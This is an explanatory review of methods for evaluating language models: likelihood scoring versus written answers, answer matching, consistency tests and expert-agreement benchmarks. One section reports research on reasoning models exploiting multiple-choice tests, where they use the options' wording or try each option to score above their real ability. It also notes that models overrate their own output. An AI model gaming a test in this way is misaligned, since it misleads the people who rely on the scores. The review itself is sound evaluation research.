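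Some of the hard questions are unclear too. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", one asks for the consequence of the dog's involvement, and the official answer is "none". Even at level 1, Claude with reasoning got only 73.3% of the hard questions right for plausible sentences and 58.3% for implausible ones, so nesting can't fully explain its score of about 60% at level 6.

The researchers report that plausibility affected people less consistently than models. But only 24 volunteers took part, and each score for people is based on 18 answers. People's accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% at level 1 to 39% at level 3, then rose to 72% at level 4, which looks more like chance than a pattern.

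### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

When a model sees the options before it reasons, the options can influence its reasoning. Given 3x + 5 = 14 and the options 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can substitute each number for x instead of solving the equation. It can also look for the odd one out, or use other clues that let models score above chance without seeing the question.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much this matters, using 25 open-weight models and 15 benchmarks. They turned multiple-choice questions into free-form ones and the other way round, leaving out questions that make no sense without options, such as those containing "which of the following". Each model answered in five formats:

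| Format | When the model sees the options | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | Never | Reasons and writes an answer |
| Options first | Before reasoning | Reasons and chooses a letter |
| Options first, with "none" | Before reasoning | The same, but one option is that no other option is correct |
| Options second | After reasoning and answering | Chooses the letter that fits its answer |
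| Options second, with "none" | After reasoning and answering | The same, but one option is that no other option is correct |

In the last two formats, ordinary models had to give the letter at once, while reasoning models could reason again before choosing.

All models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher with the options first than in the free-form format. The gain was larger for reasoning models. Small models often did worse with options, perhaps because the distractors misled them.

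Some of the gain comes from guessing. If a model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, four options should change its score as follows:

score with guessing = 0.75 × free-form score + 0.25

A model with a free-form score of 60% would then get 70%. If it actually got 85% with the options first, guessing would explain 10 of the 25 extra points. Reasoning models tended to gain more than this formula predicts.

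Seeing the options can also help a model correct a small mistake. A model that calculates 41.7 might choose 42 because it is the closest option. Such corrections explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right when shown the options first and wrong without them.

If the options only helped models express an answer they had already worked out, showing them after the reasoning should work as well as showing them before it. Raman and colleagues tested this generously, counting a question as correct if the model got it right either in the free-form format or with the options second. They needed this allowance because models often wrote the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. By the study's count, Llama 3 70B did so 9% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 40%.

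Even so, the three largest models without built-in reasoning scored higher with the options first. The gap was even wider for the Qwen3 reasoning models when the researchers switched off reasoning for the second step. These models did better when they saw the options while reasoning than when they saw them only afterwards.

When reasoning models could reason again after seeing the options, however, their combined score was higher than when they saw the options first. They had more computation and a second chance to use the options, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, hiding the options at first is a weak safeguard if the model can reason again once it sees them.

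The study treats the advantage from seeing the options early as exploitation of the test. This is fair when a model eliminates options because of their wording, but trying each number in an equation is sound mathematics and requires the model to verify answers correctly. A score obtained with the options first may overstate how well the model solves equations on its own but still accurately measure how well it chooses among proposed solutions.

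Marking errors may also account for some of the 20 to 30 points. A program extracted each free-form answer and compared it with the reference answer, so it could reject a correct answer that was worded unexpectedly. It also marked a number wrong if the model gave extra digits and got any of them wrong. Neither problem arises when the model only has to choose a letter.

In the formats that included "none", it was the correct answer to a quarter of the four-option questions, so a model that always chose it would do no better than guessing. This is fairer than making "none" always correct, as Sánchez Salido and colleagues did. When reasoning models saw the options second, including "none" lowered most of their scores by 10 to 20 points, though the Phi-4 models were an exception.

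DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" in 58% of the cases where that was the correct answer, and in 6% of the cases where one of the listed answers was correct. So "none" rarely distracted it from a correct answer, but it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was not listed.

### Reliable answers to easy questions

The models in both 2025 studies are now well behind the best ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google gave 18 newer models 544 questions that most people find easy, to see whether the models get them right every time. One question is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them.

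*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistent score, at 92.4%.

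Occasional mistakes can explain a lower score for consistency without any separate weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will give four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. A model that reasons may write different working on each try, and any of it can go wrong. The five best models could each solve at least one question in every group when they had several tries, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

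The exam also produces more errors than a typical set of easy questions would, because it concentrates on known weaknesses. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that a failure would seem absurd to people.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. One likely explanation is that reasoning starts from what the model has perceived. If the model mistakes a steaming mug for one without steam, it will get the wrong total even if it counts carefully.

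### Judging quality when there is no answer to check

Anyone can settle a disagreement about the mugs by counting them, but it is much harder to tell which of two research plans is better, because the results may take years and the rejected plan may never be tried. Expert opinion is then the best available standard, but a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced researchers about proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

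Experts' preferences matched an estimated 53% of the time before discussion, and an estimated 68% of the time for preferences they held with strong confidence afterward. The benchmark includes only strong preferences in which the scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which people would agree with the official choice an estimated 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the official choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Because there were so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both did very well on general tests of practical work.

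Fable 5 agreed with the experts more often, 69% of the time, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If these pairs are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was meant to address. This could lead a model to choose a proposal that follows its brief closely over one more likely to produce useful results.

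The 77% estimate for people is also uncertain. The team took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so the two scores could come from different people. When one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this was the case for only 50 of the 92 pairs. By either measure, people did better than the models.

TASTE doesn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning is useless for such judgements. But there are reasons to expect reasoning to help less here than in mathematics. A model can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it has no such test for an argument that a research plan is promising. Training is also harder. Developers can automatically reward a model for a correct number, but Baig and colleagues describe evaluating research ideas as a hard-to-verify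 task.

Epoch AI, a research group, found a related problem when it gave models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any of the tasks.

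The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A model might favour its own style, or it might overlook the same faults when judging the work as when producing it. Either way, the preference limits what it can learn from comparing its draft with a better one. The models that Nie and colleagues tested also overrated their own answers to factual questions, but several rounds of checking removed most of that bias. Checking could find definite errors in those answers, but a dull chart or an unoriginal research plan may contain no single mistake to catch.

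## Do likelihood scores match the answers models give?

Likelihood scoring does not measure the text a model writes, which is all users see. Even if the scoring is flawless, the highest-scoring option can differ from the written answer, because models often generate text by sampling tokens at random.

Suppose a model has to answer with a letter and gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.25, C 0.10 and D 0.05. Likelihood scoring picks A every time. A sampled answer is A 60% of the time, so it differs from the likelihood answer the other 40%. In general, if the top option has probability p, a sampled answer differs from it with probability 1 − p.

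This can raise or lower a score. If the model gave these probabilities on 100 questions and A was always correct, accuracy would be 100% under likelihood scoring and about 60% with sampled answers. If B was always correct, the figures would be 0% and about 25%.

### When the options are only some of the possible words

Models rarely assign all of the probability to the given options, since they could also write something else. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) worked out the disagreement between likelihood scores and generated answers for this case. They compared two ways of testing models for misgendering, which here means using the wrong pronoun for a person.

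In one item, a model reads that Aamari's pronouns are "xe/xem/xyrs" and that Aamari is stoic. The next sentence is "___ rarely showed any emotion". The likelihood test puts each pronoun in the blank and picks the one that makes the whole text most probable. The generation test has the model continue the text from just before the blank and checks the first pronoun it writes.

Call the text before the blank b, the text after it a, and a pronoun w. Leaving aside a correction for length, the likelihood test picks the pronoun w* that has the highest value of:

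P(w | b) × P(a | b, w)

If the next word the model writes is one of the pronouns, the probability that it differs from w* is:

disagreement = 1 − P(w* | b) / Σ P(w | b), summed over the pronouns

The disagreement is smallest when w* is also the most probable next word. In an invented example, the words before the blank give "they" a probability of 0.12, "she" 0.06 and "he" 0.02. If "they" scores highest on the likelihood test, the model will produce a different pronoun 1 − 0.12/0.20 = 40% of the time. If the words after the blank make "she" score highest instead, the disagreement rises to 70%. Those later words can't influence a model that is writing freely, because it hasn't written them yet.

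The disagreement thus has two causes: sampling is random, and the evaluator supplies wording the model would probably not have produced. The formula assumes plain sampling and one token per word, but Subramonian and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens in their experiments, which should reduce the disagreement a little.

They tested six models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families on three datasets, converting each dataset so that both tests could use it. The tests gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases overall and in 24.2% of those with the pronoun "xe". On the dataset with Aamari, the correlation between the two sets of results was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun. On another dataset, TANGO, it was between 0.40 and 0.76. TANGO's fill-in-the-blank sentences came from text the models wrote, so the better agreement there fits the second cause.

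Some of the conflicts came from marking errors. Subramonian and colleagues read 2,400 of the generated texts and found that their program, which checked only the first pronoun, missed later mistakes and counted some pronouns that referred to somebody else.

### Letters, full options and written answers

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison on multiple-choice benchmarks, using ten older models. They obtained each model's answer in three ways: from the probabilities of the option letters, from the likelihood of each full option, and from a response the model wrote. For the first two methods, the prompt listed the options. In the written responses they quote, the model also names a listed option, so the study mostly compares ways to choose from a list.

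The table shows some of the MMLU results. Agreement is the share of questions where a likelihood method and the written response gave the same answer.

| Model | Agreement, letters | Agreement, full options | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, letters | Accuracy, full options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 25.2% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 64.9% | 52.8% | 38.5% | 59.7% |
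| LLaMA-2 7B | 69.3% | 26.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 41.6% |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 84.5% | 71.6% | 55.5% | 56.6% | 61.2% |

Two methods that chose at random among four options would agree about 25% of the time. Agreement for LLaMA-1 7B was close to that level, so its likelihood scores gave practically no indication of what it would write. LLaMA-2 70B Chat had the highest agreement on MMLU, at 84.5%.

Even for that model, the written answers and letter answers differed on 15.5% of the questions, although their accuracy was only 1.1 points apart. Most of the questions it got right only by letter were offset by others it got right only in writing. When the full options were scored, accuracy was 5.7 points higher than for the written answers.

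Some disagreement is expected when a model doesn't know the answer, because a small change can alter its choice. Lyu and colleagues therefore also looked at correct answers alone. For LLaMA-2 70B Chat, the overlap with the correct written answers was 89.8% for letters and 85.4% for full options, so guessing explains only part of the disagreement.

Instruction tuning raised the agreement between letters and written answers for all three sizes of LLaMA-2, but lowered it from 43.5% to 39.2% for Mistral 7B. Results also varied by benchmark. On Belebele, a reading test in many languages, LLaMA-2 70B Chat's letters agreed with its written answers 93.4% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the same model got 55.6% right in writing but only 35.8% by letter.

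One TruthfulQA question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. In an example from the study, the model's answer was "yes" when measured by letter probabilities, but "You can't teach an old dog new tricks" when measured by full-option score or written response. In the written response, the model then added that dogs of any age can be trained. None of the three methods clearly shows what the model believed on this question.

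### When the first token is not the answer

Random sampling can't explain all such differences, because they also occur with greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used greedy decoding with six instruction-tuned models. They compared the letter with the highest probability as the first token with the option the model chose in its full response.

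An instruction-tuned model may begin with a polite phrase. Suppose it gives "Sure" a probability of 0.97 as the first token, "C" 0.004 and "A" 0.003. An evaluator who compares only the letters will record C, although the model was very unlikely to start with any letter. It may go on to write "Sure! The answer is A." (These numbers are invented.)

On MMLU, the researchers told the models to give only a single letter. Mismatches were still common in the smaller Llama 2 models:

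| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, full response | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The first-token score was always lower than the score for the full response, and the difference was largest for the models whose first-token and full-response answers mismatched most. When a model began with a letter as instructed, the two methods could not differ nearly as much.

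Refusals also caused mismatches. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but its first-token probabilities still produced an answer to each one. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common, its mismatch rate reached 66.2%. A score based on the full response correctly reflects that a user would get no answer, but it can't show whether the model could have answered correctly.

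A sample question in the prompt could also bias the first token. When the sample ended with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time on the survey questions. Its full responses were spread much more evenly over the options.

In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the written choices were also more stable. They added typing errors to MMLU questions, swapped words and changed the order of the options. They measured consistency by entropy, which is 0 if a model always chooses the same answer and 2 if it chooses each of four options equally often.

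Changing the order of the options had the largest effect. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the entropy was 1.04 for first-token choices and 0.68 for written answers. For Gemma 7B, it was 0.87 and 0.56. For Mistral 7B, whose first token matched its written answer most often (a mismatch rate of 10.2%), it was 0.52 by both methods. The advantage of written answers therefore seems to depend on whether a model starts its response with something other than its answer.

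Llama 2 began its answers with a space, and Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" first, so the team also read the probabilities at the second or third token, where the letter appeared. This made the choices slightly more stable, but the written answers were still better. For Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%, accuracy was 30.2% using the first token and 50.8% using the written answers.

The researchers also tried PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for particular letters and removes it from the probabilities. This correction can't recover the answer a model will go on to write. In the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the written answers still showed less bias towards particular letters than the corrected probabilities did.

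### No method was best for every model

Mismatches are hard to deal with because no one method always gives the better result. Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for one that did in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*. They tested four models, including two from the GPT-3.5 generation, on questions about irony, humour, metaphor and other nonliteral language.

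One study compared models' written answers with likelihood scores for the full text of each option and for its letter. It also had the models rate each option, and measured how close each option was to the question in the numerical representations that models use for text. Scoring the letters was the most accurate method for three of the models, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote its own answers. For text-davinci-002, the best method depended on the type of question.

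The study had only 20 to 40 questions of each kind, so chance may account for some of those changes. Still, a researcher who tried all five methods and reported only the best one could make a model look considerably more capable. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that researchers register their method before they run the test.

### How a response begins and whether it ends correctly

Newer models often write out their working before answering, so their first token is usually an opening word such as "First" or "Let". In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) examined whether the probability of that word is related to whether the final answer is correct. They made a model start with one of its 20 most probable first tokens, then let it continue as usual.

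They tested Gemma 4 31B on the mathematical word problems in GSM8K. These are the results for the base and instruction-tuned versions:

| Version | Correct after the most probable token | Correct after the 20th most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 70.01% | 55.30% |
| Instruction-tuned | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The instruction-tuned version gave its most likely opening word a probability of 0.995. The 20th most likely word was about three million times less probable, but starting with it made almost no difference to accuracy. The base version was clearly less accurate when it started with the less probable word.

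Across nine combinations of instruction-tuned models and datasets, the gap between the two openings was at most 6.3 points. A gap of that size can still matter when a model makes few mistakes. The largest was for Qwen3.6-27B, whose accuracy on GSM8K fell from 96.39% to 90.13%, raising its error rate from 3.6% to 9.9%. Kim and No's comparison doesn't isolate the part of the training that caused the change in Gemma.

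These results are about opening words, not option letters. A model that begins with "C" has usually given its answer, so the choice of letter affects whether it is right. But if a model would normally begin with "Let" and work towards an answer, its first-token probabilities mostly reflect its writing style.

### Checking the scores question by question

Studies by Lyu and by both teams led by Wang compared likelihood scores with the answers models wrote when choosing from a list. In July 2025, Chandak and colleagues asked how well different methods predict whether a model's free-form answer is correct. They needed a measure of agreement that accounts for chance.

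The simple percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that marks everything correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's π. If Pₒ is the observed agreement, and the two sets of verdicts mark shares p and q of the answers as correct, then:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = [(p + q) / 2]² + [1 − (p + q) / 2]²

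Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the grader that marks everything correct, p is 0.7 and q is 1, so Pₑ is 0.745. The grader's 70% agreement is slightly below that chance level, so π is −0.18.

The first test used Qwen2.5-7B and the hardest competition problems in MATH. A rule-based program can check these answers, so the researchers knew which free-form answers were right.

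| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze | 0.07 |
| Labelled multiple-choice | 0.26 |
| Separate verification of every option | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching | 0.97 to 0.98 |

The 0.97 came from a very small matching model, Qwen3-1.7B, and the 0.98 from DeepSeek-V3. With a reference answer, the small model graded much better than DeepSeek-V3 did when it had no reference and had to verify the answer itself.

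Cloze scores were nearly unrelated (0.07) to whether the model could solve a problem. But the cloze format left the model no room to write out its working, so this result doesn't establish how well cloze scoring would work on simple questions of fact.

In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and free-form results disagreed, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer itself. Separate verification gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. At those accuracies, a π of 0.43 means that the two methods agreed on only about 72% of the questions. As with LLaMA-2 70B Chat, the total was nearly correct despite many differences on individual questions.

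The comparison favours the last two methods, the judge and the matching model, because they graded the same free-form answers that the program had checked. The other three methods obtained new answers from Qwen2.5-7B in a different format. When a model samples its answers, its results can vary between attempts. If it had a 90% chance of solving each problem in one half of a test and a 10% chance in the other half, two free-form attempts would agree with a π of only 0.64. The low values for the first three methods are therefore partly due to ordinary variation between attempts.

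### Human grading and changed rankings

No program can check the answers to most questions outside mathematics, so two of the researchers graded free-form answers by hand. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, about 800 to questions from MMLU-Pro and about 800 to questions from GPQA-Diamond, a carefully checked set of 198 GPQA questions. The graders used web searches and calculators, and compared each answer with the official one.

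The methods ranked in much the same order as in mathematics. Matching by DeepSeek-V3 or a recent Llama model agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference did worse. In more than 80% of their errors as judges, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini accepted an answer that the human had rejected.

The human graders, like the matching models, compared answers with the official one, so both would mark a correct response as a mistake if the official answer was wrong. The test therefore shows that models can compare answers about as well as people can, but it doesn't check whether the official answers are right.

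The researchers also kept only questions that were clear without the options and had a single correct answer, however it was worded. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The filtering removed many questions about law, psychology and history, and increased the share with numerical answers. The high agreement applies to questions of this kind and is little evidence about questions with several good answers.

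On the remaining GPQA-Diamond questions, models scored more than 20 points lower when they had to write an answer than when they chose from four options. The best of them got about 60% right in writing. Guessing on the other 40% would add only about 10 points to a model's multiple-choice score, so it would not explain a gap that large. The models tested are now well behind the leading ones.

Grading written answers changed the ranking of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues compared, because some models lost more than others. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably in rank on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Chandak and colleagues think the commercial models may have moved up because their developers train them for conversation, but the researchers did not test this.

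The choice of matching model had little effect on the order. Rankings by DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-4B did not differ significantly. The choice of questions mattered more. When the researchers put back the MMLU-Pro questions they had removed, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also dropped considerably, although neither had on the filtered set.

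## When should a benchmark use likelihood scoring?

Likelihood scores can be useful even when they poorly predict what a model will write, because not every benchmark is meant to measure written answers. A developer may want to know whether a half-trained model is improving, and a researcher may want to know what a model's probabilities encode. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the online textbook RLHF Book, describes likelihood scoring as the standard method during pretraining, when models can't always answer in a clean format. Since about 2024, the standard method after further training has been to let the model write an answer, then extract and check it.

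### Choosing training data with small models

Training a large model is expensive, so developers often train several small ones on different collections of text and pick the collection that produces the best small model. In October 2026, Qian and colleagues examined how much this choice depends on test design. Their 26 models had 2 billion parameters each and differed only in their training text, which was in Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. They tested each model at 11 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training), using 80 tasks in total.

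Two reasonable-looking setups ranked six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders. One setup used the cloze format and counted correct answers, with no correction for length. The other used lettered options and measured the probability of the correct letter. The setups also combined results across tasks differently. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was −0.6, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical), so the setups agreed on which model was better in only three of the 15 pairs. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web pages, came first in the cloze setup and last in the lettered one. Two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top.

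Nobody knows the true ranking, so the team looked for three properties that a useful score should have:

1. It rises as training continues. The team measured this by the rank correlation between the amount of training text and the score.
2. It is clearly better than guessing. The team took the best final score, subtracted the score for guessing, and divided by how much the models' scores typically varied over their last five checkpoints.
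3. It ranks the models in much the same order from one checkpoint to the next.

They then compared setups that differed in only one choice and counted how often each option did better on these criteria. They repeated the analysis on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The percentages in each group don't add up to 100 because they also tested other options.

| Option | Comparisons won, 2B models | Comparisons won, larger models |
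|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Labelled multiple-choice format | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Accuracy is a poor measure for small models because it misses gradual progress. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.02 to 0.15 during training while a distractor stays at 0.20, the model has learned something, but its accuracy on that question stays at zero.

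However, the probability of the correct answer can also rise without the model getting better at choosing it. A model that learns to predict a letter after "Answer:" will give all four letters a higher probability, including the correct one. OPT 30B, for example, had learned to predict a letter but still couldn't choose the right one. The lettered setup may therefore have partly ranked the Norwegian models by how well they had learned to predict a letter.

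Dividing each option's probability by the total probability of all the options would remove this effect. Qian and colleagues could test that measure only in Norwegian, where it did worse on their criteria than the undivided probability. But the undivided probability may look better partly because it also rises as a model becomes more familiar with the format.

The researchers warn that a steady signal may not be valid. A setup can do well on all three criteria while measuring only a narrow ability, or while missing differences between training texts that matter later. Some choices also improve a criterion automatically. When the researchers tried several wordings of a prompt, the best score was further above chance than the average score in 80% of comparisons. The best of several varying scores is higher than their average even when a model is guessing.

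For models of both sizes, five worked examples in the prompt were better than none, and several wordings were better than one. The evidence on formats is more limited, because the team could compare them only in Finnish and Norwegian. For the larger models, the Norwegian results favoured the hybrid format, which lists the options without letters.

### When to switch from cloze to letters

With the OLMES standard, evaluators don't have to decide in advance whether a model is ready for lettered options. Gu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) developed it in 2024 because published scores for the same model often weren't comparable. A public leaderboard that used the cloze format listed ARC-Challenge scores of 59.4% for Llama 2 13B and 60.2% for Llama 3 8B, so the two looked about equally good. Meta used lettered options and reported 67.6% and 78.6%.

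Under OLMES, an evaluator tests every base model in both formats, with five fixed worked examples, and reports the higher score. The standard also fixes the prompt and the correction for length or word frequency on each benchmark, which leaves evaluators less room to choose a method after seeing the results.

Gu and colleagues tested both formats on 15 base models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored barely above chance when answering with letters but clearly above chance in the cloze format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% in the cloze format. They also tracked a version of OLMo 7B during training. Its MMLU score with letters stayed near chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, then overtook its cloze score.

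The rule keeps a weak model from scoring at chance just because it can't use letters, and it doesn't lower a strong model's score. But the reported scores may then come from different formats. The original OLMo 7B scores 46.4% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format, while the later version scores 66.9% with letters. Some of that 20-point improvement may come from learning to use the lettered format. Similarly, a model's reported score could start to rise during training when it learns the format, even if it has learned no more science. Publishing both scores would let readers see this effect.

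A developer also needs to know whether a small change in a score is real. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a set of testing tools that builds on OLMES, compares two checkpoints question by question. It reports each score with a standard error and the smallest difference one can reliably distinguish from noise. These figures help a developer judge random variation, but they can't show whether the format suits the model.

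### A cheap substitute for written answers

A model has to run once per token to write an answer, but only once to score an existing one. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) tested whether likelihood scores could replace written answers in routine checks during training. They used checkpoints of eight base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and four benchmarks that normally require the model to write an answer: GSM8K, TriviaQA, HumanEval and SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage.

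They converted the questions to the cloze format in three versions, two of which had distractors. One TriviaQA question asks which European country was the first to abolish capital punishment, and the official answer is Norway. In the first version, the distractors were answers to other questions ("Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6"). In the second, a language model wrote plausible ones (Germany, Italy and Poland). The third used only the log-likelihood of the correct answer.

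The table shows the correlation between each version's scores and the written scores during training, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how much faster the test ran with distractors than with written answers.

| Benchmark | Plausible distractors | Random distractors | Correct answer only | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.58 | 13.4 |
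| SQuAD | not tested | 0.87 | 0.19 | 5.5 |
| HumanEval | 0.86 | 0.86 | −0.19 | 130.6 |

Hangya and colleagues report an average speedup of more than 35 times, but most of it comes from HumanEval, where the time fell from nearly two hours to less than a minute. The average speedup on the other three benchmarks is 7 times.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most scores rise during training and almost any two benchmarks will therefore be correlated. MMLU, which has entirely different questions, had a correlation of 0.85 with the written TriviaQA scores, about as high as the converted TriviaQA questions did. Ranking the models is a harder test because a shared upward trend doesn't make the rankings agree. The versions with distractors ranked the models in a similar order to the written scores, with rank correlations between 0.67 and 1.00, though eight models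 are too few for a precise estimate.

The poor results for the correct answer alone seem to contradict Qian and colleagues' finding that its probability gave the most useful signal, possibly because Qian's team averaged probabilities over the questions, while Hangya's added up log-likelihoods. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to the correct answer on each of ten questions. With more training, nine of these probabilities rise to 0.20 and one falls to 0.0001. The average probability rises to 0.18, but the sum of the log-likelihoods falls. Hangya's team also gave its models no worked examples on TriviaQA. On that benchmark, the total log-likelihood fell during training while the written answers improved, and the team did not establish why.

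GSM8K was the exception because its correct answers include the steps of the solution. When the team scored only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13.

Hangya and colleagues advise against dropping written tests altogether. They also predicted a checkpoint's written score from its likelihood score, using a line fitted to the three previous checkpoints. With distractors, the error was at most 5.4 percentage points on any of the four benchmarks. This method still requires written scores for the earlier checkpoints, so it only reduces the number of written tests.

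Likelihood scoring is a riskier substitute for written answers when the models being compared have different kinds of training data. According to *daVinci-LLM* (2026), base models that saw many questions and answers during pretraining gain disproportionately when they have to write their answers. Two models with similar knowledge can therefore have similar likelihood scores but very different scores on written answers, and their order can reverse. A developer who used only likelihood scores to decide how many questions and answers to include in pretraining could underestimate their benefit.

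### When the probabilities are the subject

Likelihood scoring is appropriate when the probabilities themselves matter. For example, minimal pairs like the sentences about the archer are still a suitable test of which events a model expects in text.

Some products use a language model to score or rank existing texts, such as item titles in a recommendation system. *daVinci-LLM* recommends likelihood tests for these uses and tests of written answers for chatbots. The likelihood score helps determine the ranking in such a product, so a bias such as a preference for short titles is one of its faults. The test should use the same correction for bias as the product, since a different one could hide the fault.

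Likelihoods can also show how similar two models are. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make one model resemble another by choosing its mixture of training text. To check the result, the researchers compared the length-adjusted probabilities that the two models gave the correct answers on several benchmarks. Accuracy would be a cruder measure, because two models can get the same number of questions right while giving the correct answers very different probabilities.

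A more ambitious use is to predict how good a base model will become after further training. A base model's written responses to instructions give little indication of this. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) instead takes pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another judge prefer, and checks whether the base model gives the preferred one a higher log-likelihood:

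log P(preferred response | prompt) > log P(other response | prompt)

The argument relies on how direct preference optimisation, a common training method, works. It starts from the base model and shifts its probabilities towards preferred responses. If the base model already ranks the responses correctly, training has less to change. But the two responses may differ in length and style, in which case the comparison has the same problems as any other raw likelihood score. The base model could also rank the two responses correctly while giving both a tiny probability, so the test doesn't show what the model would write.

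### How answer matching works

A test of a chatbot should grade the text it writes. Answer matching, the method that Chandak and colleagues recommend, can turn existing multiple-choice questions into such a test:

1. **Filter the questions.** Some make no sense without their options. DeepSeek-V3 rated the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro from 1 to 10 on whether one could answer them without the options. About 5,500 scored at least 8.
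2. **Remove the options.** The correct option becomes the reference answer.
3. **Generate the answers.** The model can reason as long as it likes, up to a generous limit, but must mark its final answer. The evaluator grades only that part.
4. **Match them.** A second model sees the question, the reference and the final answer, and decides whether the two answers match. Its instructions tell it not to judge whether the answer is correct.
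5. **Audit a sample by hand.** People grade some of the same answers, which shows how far one can trust the matching model. They also check that each question is specific enough and has only one correct answer.

An answer matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference. For example, "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not vice versa. Numbers must be within 1% of the reference.

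The audit is the slowest step. Each of the two graders spent about a minute per answer on MMLU-Pro and about five minutes per question on GPQA-Diamond, with four answers to each question. That comes to roughly 30 hours per person. An evaluator who reuses the audited questions doesn't have to repeat all this work for each new model.

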